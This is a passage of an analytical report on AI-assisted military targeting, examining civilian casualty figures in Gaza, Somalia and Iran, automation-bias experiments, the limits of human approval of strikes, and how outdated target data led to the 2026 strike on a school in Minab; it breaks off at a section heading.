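In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian published figures from a classified database that Israeli military intelligence keeps on its enemies' losses. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, the database listed 47,653 members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, with names taken mostly from documents captured from the groups. By May 2025, the army had marked 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in all. Gaza's Health Ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, put the total death toll at 53,000 at the time.

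The journalists subtracted one figure from the other:

civilian share = 1 − (fighters killed ÷ total killed) = 1 − (8,900 ÷ 53,000) ≈ 83 per cent

Counting only the certain deaths gives 86 per cent.

*How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data* (Mohr, 2025) sets out five objections by Salo Aizenberg of the media watchdog Honest Reporting. He argues that the list omits three groups of fighters: members of smaller armed groups, men who joined during the war, and those whose bodies the army could not identify. He also argues that the calculation counts members of Hamas's political wing as civilians, and that the ministry's total includes natural deaths and people killed by Hamas.

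The objection about missing fighters is a good one, and the magazine's own sources conceded that the true number of fighters killed was probably higher. Every unlisted fighter among the dead lowers the civilian share, so "at least 83 per cent" is a poor description. The objection about the political wing is weaker because, under the law of war, officials with no military function are civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting.

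The Forward's *There's a shocking new report on civilian deaths in Gaza* is also sceptical of the 83 per cent figure, but adds that the ministry's death toll may be too low. It cites a review in The Lancet that put the toll as much as 40 per cent higher, and many bodies remained under the rubble. The following calculation combines the two uncertainties, using the Israeli army's public figures of 17,000 and 20,000 dead fighters.

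| Fighters killed | Civilian share if 53,000 died | Civilian share if 74,200 died |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 | 86% | 90% |
| 8,900 | 83% | 88% |
| 17,000 | 68% | 77% |
| 20,000 | 62% | 73% |

Civilians are a clear majority of the dead in every case. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in 2024 that about one civilian had died for each militant. By May 2025 that ratio would have required 26,500 dead fighters, well above the 20,000 that the departing chief of staff had claimed in January. The army's higher figures are also less reliable than the database. An intelligence source said the 17,000 figure came from a Southern Command estimate that had no list of names and relied heavily on field commanders' reports. One battalion in Rafah recorded as terrorists about 100 people it had killed, although one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed.

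The army at first did not dispute the journalists' findings. Three weeks later it called the figures incorrect, without explaining why.

Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which has tracked wars since 1989, said that civilians had made up a larger share of the dead only in Srebrenica, Rwanda and Mariupol. Stone and Rose defend Israel's conduct, arguing from casualty data that the ratio of civilian to combatant deaths fell during the war and that the bombing was not indiscriminate. Evacuations, more ground combat or the tighter limits that came later could have caused such a fall. These totals cannot be used to judge Lavender, because they include people killed by tanks, artillery and infantry, and by air strikes that analysts planned without it.

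### Somalia: before and after Maven

US forces in Somalia began using Project Maven's image recognition at the Baledogle airbase in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, compares the two years before that date with the two years after it and finds no evidence that the technology reduced harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes in the first period and 153 in the second, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured a civilian rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

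Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people. On that basis, the larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

The second part could easily be chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and a little over one in five of 153 is about 32. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide roughly one time in five. With so few strikes, a moderate improvement could also go undetected.

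Even without AI, a change in the rules could explain the increase in strikes. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The Nation's *Death From Above* explains that US forces could now attack anyone they considered a member of the armed group Al Shabaab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and fewer agencies had to vet them.

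The timing suggests that strikes began to rise under the looser rules, before Maven arrived. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* reproduces a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found that US strikes in Yemen and Somalia more than tripled in Trump's first year in office. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. The investigation's "before" period also includes nine months under the looser rules, so it mixes two policies. Comparing those nine months with the nine that followed would be more informative, because the policy was similar and the main known difference was Maven, but each period would contain very few strikes.

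According to Bot Mutiny, Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The military's own count is no better guide. In 2019, US Africa Command claimed that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that, on the same day, Amnesty International alleged that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians.

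The early software may have been too unreliable to make strikes more accurate. Katrina Manson reports in her book *Project Maven* that the first models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. But the models may have done better in Somalia, because developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

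### Iran, 2026

US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 2,000 within the first week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, called this nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

Accounts of the final total differ slightly. Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury* reports that the White House credited US forces with more than 13,000 targets and 10,200 flights in 38 days. *U.S. Admiral Says Operation EPIC FURY Rolled Back ‘40 Years’*, an account of Cooper's Senate testimony, gives more than 13,500 strikes but attributes them to US and Israeli forces together. Both give the same number of flights, so one is probably wrong about whose operation it was. Either total averages about 350 a day, below Israel's rate in the first five weeks in Gaza.

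It is unclear how many of these strikes Maven supported. Klare reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets. Cooper confirmed that his forces used advanced AI tools but did not name them, according to DefenseScoop. The White House's total included more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Fewer people live near radars and missile launchers than near junior militants. If the Iran campaign killed fewer civilians per strike than Israel's campaign in Gaza, the choice of targets alone might explain the difference.

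A reliable comparison would need a nearly complete count of civilian deaths across Iran. On the campaign's first day, a missile strike on a school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Even if every other strike had killed no civilians, the campaign would still have averaged 1.3 civilian deaths per 100 targets. Leaving two or three such strikes out of the count could completely change the result.

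### The case that AI made strikes more discriminating

Armed forces and their suppliers claim that AI protects civilians. When Israel announced in November 2023 that it was using the Gospel, a senior intelligence official promised great damage to the enemy and "minimal damage to non-combatants". Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Cooper has said that the United States does not target civilians and takes every report of casualties seriously, according to Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Chief Says Operation Epic Fury Destroyed 90% of Iran’s Defense Industrial*.

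The figures they offer mostly measure output. Kochavi cited 100 targets a day, and Cooper cited thousands of strikes and said that processes that once took days now take seconds. These are good reasons for a commander to want the software. They would be evidence about harm to civilians only if someone had shown that faster targeting was also more accurate, or that it shortened the war.

B., the Lavender officer, made a better argument. He said he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger distort judgement, and software applies the same cut-off score to everyone. But officers who were themselves angry or under pressure could lower that score, and B. said they did.

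Article 36, a British campaign group, thinks the record already justifies a halt. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) argue that AI has so far brought more attacks with little human evaluation, and that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh harm in actual wars. The war in Gaza supports their description. But Israel might not have killed fewer people without the software, since an army determined to bomb on that scale could have picked its targets more crudely.

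### Separating AI from everything else

In Gaza, the effects of AI and the new rules may be impossible to separate even in principle, because many of the deaths depended on both. Before the war, officers assembled the evidence against each human target by hand, and the list contained a few dozen senior men. Once the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target, it needed software to find tens of thousands of them. The new policy would have led to fewer strikes on homes without Lavender, and the air force would have had little use for a list of junior militants under the old policy.

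In Somalia and Iran, too much changed at once, which makes the effect of AI on civilian harm hard to isolate. The toll also depends on the rules for strikes, the number of strikes, the kind of target and how many people live nearby. Comparing a strike on a refugee camp in Gaza with one on a radar station in Iran would reveal very little about the software used to find the targets.

A fair test of Lavender could begin before anyone fires a weapon. The Israeli army did part of this when it checked several hundred of the names Lavender produced. It could also have included an equal number of names that analysts had chosen without Lavender, from the same ranks and districts, and had them all checked by people who did not know which were which. Unlike the 90 per cent figure alone, the difference in error rates would show whether the software identified people better than the analysts did.

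Testing the effect on actual deaths would take longer. Armed forces usually introduce new software unit by unit, and they could choose the order at random, keep the rules of engagement constant and have outsiders count the casualties. They would need to compare total deaths as well as deaths per strike, in case units with AI attacked more often. If, for example, AI reduced the share of strikes that harm civilians from 20 to 15 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement would require about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without it. The Somalia analysis covered 217 strikes in total. The Iran campaign was easily large enough, provided that the Pentagon recorded which strikes Maven supported and that somebody counted the dead from every strike.

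## Is approval by a human a real check?

The Pentagon answers most worries about AI in targeting by pointing to the person who approves the strike. According to CNN, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Admiral Cooper said in a clip that opens Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Both statements could be true even if the approval rarely catches a mistake. To catch one, the person needs time, evidence that did not come from the software, the skill to interpret it and the authority to refuse.

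US rules leave these conditions mostly open. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who worked on Project Maven in its early days, said of the phrase that "you can parse that all day long" during *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a June 2026 panel at the Council on Foreign Relations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that only recommends targets. CNN reports that the law holds commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain they may use AI. Neither the directive nor the law sets a minimum time for reviewing a target that Maven proposes.

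### Seconds per decision

According to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, the US military has set itself the goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. How long each person has depends on how many people share the work:

time per decision = (people × 3,600 seconds) ÷ (decisions per hour × people needed for each decision)

If 20 people make 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, with one person per decision, each decision gets 72 seconds. If two people must examine each decision, each person has 36 seconds for it. The article does not define a tactical decision, and the term could cover moving a drone or assigning a unit, so the goal is not necessarily 1,000 approved strikes an hour. The article also says that Cooper seemingly confirmed that US forces had reached the goal, but his remark about processes that now take seconds is a weaker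 claim.

The actual rate of strikes in Iran was much lower. The last two columns are calculated, and the last assumes that 20 reviewers were on duty around the clock, with one reviewer per target. Schogol reports that the figure for 96 hours comes from a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

| Period | Targets | Average interval between targets | Review time with 20 reviewers |
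|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 96 hours | 2,000 | 173 seconds | 58 minutes |
| 38 days | 13,000 | 253 seconds | 84 minutes |

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, another member of the panel, estimated that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 70 seconds per decision. That is roughly the time between strikes, and it would equal the review time only if one person checked every target that same day. Staff can also start reviewing earlier. If each review takes three days, 1,000 targets a day means 3,000 are under review at any time, which is feasible with enough people. A fast campaign therefore does not prove that anyone rushed the approvals.

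The testimony from Gaza is stronger evidence because it describes the review itself. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name that Lavender produced said he had "zero value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He used the time to check that the target was male, since the armed groups do not recruit women. This would catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his sister, but not if he had given it to his brother.

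Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, doubt the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide. In a footnote, they suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were prepared to accept. The two accounts are compatible, because a commander who accepts a 10 per cent error rate has little reason to require a longer check. A longer check was probably feasible. If twenty officers had divided the 37,000 names between them and spent ten minutes on each name, each officer would have needed about 308 hours, or 26 twelve-hour shifts.

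### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Supporters of Maven often compare it with targeting during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Vision of Humanity says that 20 soldiers using the system in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon handled a targeting workload that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Probasco, say that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps handled urgent targets as well as the 2003 targeting cell, which needed more than 2,000 support staff. They also say that Maven made accurate targeting 100 times faster, but this may just restate the saving in staff, since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100.

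Neither account explains how the military measured the workload, how many targets each group handled or how many of those targets were wrong. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war, in which the enemy was hiding and the intelligence was often bad. If the 2,000 include support staff, the 20 should also include the engineers and data labellers who keep Maven running. The claim is reasonable evidence that the software saves a great deal of labour, but not that the smaller team would notice as many mistakes.

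Whether replacing the other 1,980 people with software harms civilians depends on what those people did. If they only copied coordinates from one system to another, civilians lose no protection. If some of them knew the district and might have remembered that a barracks had become a clinic, the loss could be serious. Suppose each person who handles a file has a 5 per cent chance of spotting a particular error. With ten people, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. With two people, it is about 10 per cent. This assumes that they check independently, which overstates the larger team's advantage, because people check less carefully when they expect a colleague to do it.

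Automation could in principle give the remaining staff more time for each file. Shanahan said he used to hope for this but is no longer sure, "because the pressure has become so intense to do more". In his experience, about two weeks into any campaign, when staff have worked through the planned targets, commanders start asking for more.

The software's design may also encourage speed. The panel discussed a presentation in which Stanley walked through approving a target on Palantir's platform. Feldstein counted four clicks and compared the platform to customer-management software.

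### Experiments on deference

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested it with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times without learning which answers were right.

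| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people did worse than chance after the robot disagreed with them. If people are right 65 per cent of the time and a robot disagrees with them at random, the robot is wrong in 65 per cent of the disagreements, so deferring to it introduces more errors than it corrects. People who kept their answers after the robot agreed reported about 16 per cent more confidence, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

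The robot's human appearance explains little of this. In the second experiment, one version of the robot gave its advice in a plain text box, as military software might, and people still changed 65 per cent of the identifications it disagreed with.

Holbrook and colleagues warn that the task does not resemble real military procedure. One difference is that participants could not look at the evidence again. Someone with a hazy memory and no idea of the robot's record might sensibly give some weight to its opinion. The experiments also had no human adviser, so they cannot show whether participants trusted the machine in particular or would have trusted any second opinion.

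Horowitz and Kahn compared advice from an AI with advice from a human in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They could change their answer after receiving a recommendation that was right or wrong at random. Some were told that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human analyst. The adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing, and participants were especially likely to change their answers when it had been extensively tested. Over-reliance on AI followed a curve resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding. Participants with more knowledge were better at judging the advice.

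Both experiments are older than the current generation of military software, and their participants were mostly civilians. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of cases and the civilians in 11.6 per cent. (A table elsewhere in the paper puts the rates at 14 and 23 per cent, a similar gap.) The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

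Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that training may be the reason. The difference between well-tested and untested advisers supports their conclusion. The cadets' lower rate of switching is weaker evidence, because they were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. Neither group switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to a colleague.

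In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned the robot's moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. This is another reason to be cautious about assuming blind trust. But people do not always know what has influenced them, and a moral dilemma invites more reflection than a label on an image.

Cadets have not yet done the job, and Kahn and colleagues describe behavioural research on automation bias in armed forces as limited. A simulated task cannot show how often a trained targeting officer would accept a bad recommendation. Officers may know where their software tends to fail, and they can telephone an analyst or ask for another image. They may also be exhausted, frightened or under orders to produce more targets. It would be wrong to apply the figure of about 60 per cent from Holbrook's experiments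 to Maven. The experiments do establish that telling people they are in charge does not stop them from deferring, since the robot in the first experiment had stressed to participants that the final decision was theirs.

Better software may make the human check weaker. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system gets 10 of every 100 files wrong and a wary reviewer catches half of the errors, so five wrong targets get through. An improved system gets only two wrong, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches only a tenth of the errors, so on average 1.8 get through. Civilians are safer with the improved system, but the reviewer now stops only one wrong target in every 500 files. A promise that "humans make decisions" therefore refers to a check that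 provides very little of the remaining protection.

### Planned targets and tired analysts

Defenders of current practice say the worry applies much less to planned targets than to those that appear without warning. Shanahan said that forces can strike an unexpected target less than ten minutes after finding it. A three-star commander usually decides whether to hit it. Staff have longer to work on planned targets, and the most sensitive ones may need approval from a four-star general, the defence secretary or the White House.

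This answers the worry that a lone officer clicks through 1,000 strikes, but it is less reassuring about each target in a large set. Shanahan expects that a person checks every one, but he also said that the commander relies on the team's work and may discuss a routine target only briefly. If each level assumes that the level below has examined the intelligence, four people may have signed off on a target that only one of them checked. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to look for new evidence. Otherwise, the evidence is just older when the commander approves the strike.

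The other reply is that people make deadly mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Psychologists call such unjustified distrust "algorithm aversion". A rule that encouraged officers to overrule software more often would prevent some errors and cause others.

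Shanahan thinks that critics sometimes hold machines to a higher standard than people, and he rightly wants armed forces to compare the error rates of people alone, machines alone and the two together. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official on the same panel, said it is best practice for a unit other than the one that carried out the strike to assess the result. She also thinks that faster targeting makes it harder to be certain of the target's identity and to limit collateral damage.

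Human checks do sometimes work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Democracy Now! about an Associated Press investigation of language models that the Israeli army used to translate intercepted Arabic. One model had confused the word for a payment with the word for a payload, which put people on a target list, but someone caught the error. Catching an error like this requires a person who reads Arabic and has access to the original message, because an officer who sees only the English summary might not notice anything wrong.

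### The September hearing and proposed rules

Witnesses told a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment (Feldstein again) and the University of Massachusetts Boston. It lists no serving officer and nobody from Palantir, so the hearing lacked the people who could best have explained how long a review takes.

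Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) proposes that the speed and scale of a system should stay "within the cognitive capacities of users". It calls for a moratorium until states meet this and other conditions. The principle is sound but hard to apply, because the time a person needs to check a target depends on what it is. A few seconds may be enough for a tank in an open field, but even an hour may be too short for an office building.

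Armed forces could measure those capacities. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray feed. In training, a military could do the same with target files, planting errors such as an outdated photograph or a phone that has changed hands, and counting how many its reviewers catch at different speeds. If reviewers caught 80 per cent of the errors in ten minutes and 15 per cent in 72 seconds, commanders would know how many more errors reviewers miss at the faster pace. Repeating the test over several months would show whether the reviewers were losing their skills. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) lists loss of skill, automation bias and confirmation bias among the ways that human control can become nominal.

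Congress has considered other remedies. The House committee's plan to extend Directive 3000.09 to target selection would be a "big change", Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In July 2026, three House members introduced a separate bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Approval by an officer who has only 20 seconds to review each target might meet that requirement.

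The bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source that does not rely on AI. This is the better provision because it adds independent evidence to the signature. It would not catch every error, since records that people compile can also be wrong or out of date, as the record for the school in Minab apparently was.

### The last person to approve

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out. The light going out meant only that the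 system had sent the signal to close the valve. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

Target approval can work the same way. Suppose an officer has 72 seconds to review a file, approves the target, and the building turns out to be full of families. Other people decided how many targets the command needed each day and how many reviewers to assign. Engineers chose which facts would appear on the screen, and an intelligence agency had not updated the building's entry for years. But the officer's approval looks most like a decision to kill. Punishing the officer would not change the information on the screen or the time allowed for the next reviewer.

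The idea does not excuse everyone who approves a strike. An officer who had an hour to decide, saw evidence that the building was a home and approved the attack anyway bears serious responsibility, whether or not a court could prove criminal intent. The idea also applies better to a junior analyst than to a three-star commander, who can slow the process down, ask for more staff or refuse a target.

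Khlaaf is more worried that the software will be blamed. She says AI systems are "often used to launder accountability", because an organisation can attribute a decision to the machine even though its own people chose to rely on it. She holds responsible the people who design these systems and those who deploy them knowing they are unreliable. In either case, an inquiry that examines only the final approval will miss the people who set the pace, the staffing and the acceptable rate of error.

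## How did a precise missile come to hit a school in Minab?

The missiles that hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 probably landed where American planners had sent them. The planners' records listed the building as part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base, although a fence had separated it from the base for about ten years. The strike, on the first day of the war, killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

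### A school day

Saturday is a school day in Iran. Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local Baluch families, according to AP (2026), which reconstructed the morning from interviews, video and satellite images. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40, and at 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Staff in Minab began calling parents.

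Airwars (2026) collected dozens of accounts from survivors, families and Iranian media. One mother said her call came at 11.08. She said her husband reached the school at 11.20, just as a missile struck, and died there with their daughter. A teacher who was standing in the schoolyard put the first impact at about 11.16. By these accounts, a family called at 11.08 had between 8 and 12 minutes to collect a child.

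Several survivors describe two impacts. A spokesman for the education ministry counted three, and AP could not establish the number. The teacher said that the second missile came less than a minute after the first, but a Red Crescent doctor said that staff had time to move pupils into the prayer room before the second missile hit it. Both accounts could be right if some classes were already in the prayer room. Another teacher, Nasim Neyestani, had started calling parents on her own initiative, and they collected 14 of her 22 pupils. She left her classroom, which remained mostly intact, and took the other eight to the prayer room because the school's administration thought it safer. She died there with them.

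### Counting the dead

The published death tolls vary, partly because some of them count only students.

| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Governor of Minab | 28 February | 51 students |
| Iran's education ministry | 1 March | 149 students |
| Iranian officials | by 11 March | at least 175 people |
| Prosecutor of Minab County | 9 April | 156 people, including 120 students |
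| Airwars | updated 8 October | 157 to 168 people, including 123 to 125 children |

For months, the most commonly reported death toll was 168. CNN cited Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 teachers had been killed, but other outlets cited state media as giving 168 as the total for everyone. The prosecutor later revised that total to 156, so CNN probably mistook the total for the number of children.

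The prosecutor's count, which includes an unborn child, is fairly credible. It relied on DNA tests for many of the bodies, and it lowered a number that the Iranian government had been using for propaganda. AP reports that the national football team arrived at the World Cup wearing "#168" pins and that Iran's negotiators called themselves "Minab 168". Airwars found independent sources for 152 of the prosecutor's 156 names. Two pairs of names on Airwars's own list are so similar that they may refer to the same two boys, which could account for the small remaining difference. The early figures above 170 now look too high.

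No outside body could count the dead at the site. Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet on the first day of the war, and families feared retribution if they spoke to the foreign press.

### What outsiders found

Outsiders worked out most of what had happened in less than two weeks. Al Jazeera reported on 3 March that satellite images showed the school had been clearly separate from the military site for at least ten years. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, CNN) reports that the school building and the base were in one compound in 2013, but that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times (2026) found that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the site now had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and pink and blue walls.

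The school was also easy to find online. A Reuters investigation, published in the Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school had a website with dozens of photographs of pupils and appeared in a local business directory. Ali and Stewart (2026) report in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* that archived copies of the website mentioned the Guards' compound next door. So a search for the base might have turned up the school.

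Evidence about the weapon came mainly from Iranian media. On 8 March the investigative group Bellingcat identified where a video from Mehr News, a semi-official agency, was filmed. The video shows a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, hitting the naval base while smoke is already rising from the direction of the school. The United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Iran's state broadcaster also published four photographs of missile fragments on a table in front of the ruins. Experts at the Open Source Munitions Portal, a joint project of Airwars and Armament Research Services, identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk.

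Neither the video nor the fragments show conclusively what hit the school. The video shows a missile hitting the base, and both CNN and TIME (2026) said they could not verify where the fragments came from. The link to the school depends on the timing and the pattern of damage. Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, with the school among the buildings hit.

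That pattern makes a stray missile unlikely. Suppose the school stood 50 metres from the nearest intended target and the missile had a CEP of 10 metres. If the guidance worked, the chance of landing at least 50 metres from the aim point would be 0.5^25, or about 3 in 100 million. A guidance failure could more plausibly cause such a miss, but two failures would be very unlikely to bring two missiles down on the same building. The planners had probably made the school an aim point.

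On 7 March, President Trump told reporters that the strike "was done by Iran", whose munitions he described as very inaccurate. Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* traces the claim to an early US intelligence assessment that the missile was Iranian. Officials dismissed that assessment almost immediately. Two days before Trump spoke, Reuters had reported that US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible.

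On 9 March Trump suggested that Iran might also have Tomahawks. Munitions experts told CNN that this was false. In late June he said, "I don't think it was us," because there had been "missiles flying all over the place". An inaccurate Iranian missile would not explain a line of hits on separate buildings, most of them inside an Iranian base.

### The wrong label

On 11 March the New York Times reported the preliminary findings of the US military's inquiry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the armed forces develop targets, had passed on a "target coding" that labelled the school building as military, and officers at Central Command had used the agency's outdated data to create the target coordinates. A US official confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to an American strike.

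The coordinates may have been accurate, but the description of the site was wrong. That error could also have kept the school off the no-strike list, if staff were still drafting the list from database codes. The Times also reports that the DIA had historically given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, which may be why the entry stayed wrong for so long.

A US official told AP that one analyst had noticed the change and identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the information did not reach enough of the agencies and military staffs involved. According to Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Bloomberg reported in September that the analyst had recorded the finding in 2019 in a system not connected to the main target database. This is a second-hand summary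 in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, but it is consistent with what the official told AP.

A recent photograph might also have revealed the mistake. CNN found one from December 2025 that shows dozens of people in the school's courtyard, apparently playing. It was at most 89 days old on the day of the strike, so it would have met the 90-day limit for collateral damage estimates in the Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction. It is not clear whether any planner looked at it. An analyst who expected to see a barracks might have mistaken the people for recruits.

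Officers at Central Command are responsible for checking what the intelligence agencies send them. According to the Times, they are expected to compare old DIA data with newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The investigators were still trying to find out why nobody had done so.

### Alerts that commanders bypassed

In July, CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources said that the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

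The warnings appeared in MIDB and MARS, two databases that the DIA oversees. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting for China's state news agency, gives the fullest account of how commanders came to bypass them. The Pentagon's leaders kept pressing for more targets shortly before the war and in its first weeks. Analysts had too little time to update every entry, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to US forces. They left many low-priority entries unchanged, some of them ten years old, including the one for the Minab site.

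Updating the mobile targets first made sense, because a launcher can move within an hour and can fire on American troops. But a fixed building on a low-priority list will still be there a week later, so commanders could have delayed strikes on the unchecked buildings with little military disadvantage. If the base held something urgent, the obvious precaution would have been to check that one site again.

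An alert that an entry is old does not show whether it is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 of the first 1,000 targets had expired entries and that 1 per cent of those 400 buildings had since passed into civilian use. Bypassing the alerts would put four civilian buildings on the strike list, and nobody would know which four. If comparing old and new images took an hour per entry, 20 analysts could check all 400 in 20 hours each. The real numbers may have been much less favourable, but a delay of days would have been short compared with the years the Minab entry had been wrong.

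CNN's sources are anonymous, and they have not said which commanders saw the warnings or whether the alert for Minab stood out from the others. Dismissing hundreds of routine notices at once would be a different mistake from reading a warning about this compound and ignoring it. One source quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) said officials knew within days that old information had caused the error.

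### Human error, bad process or too much trust in AI

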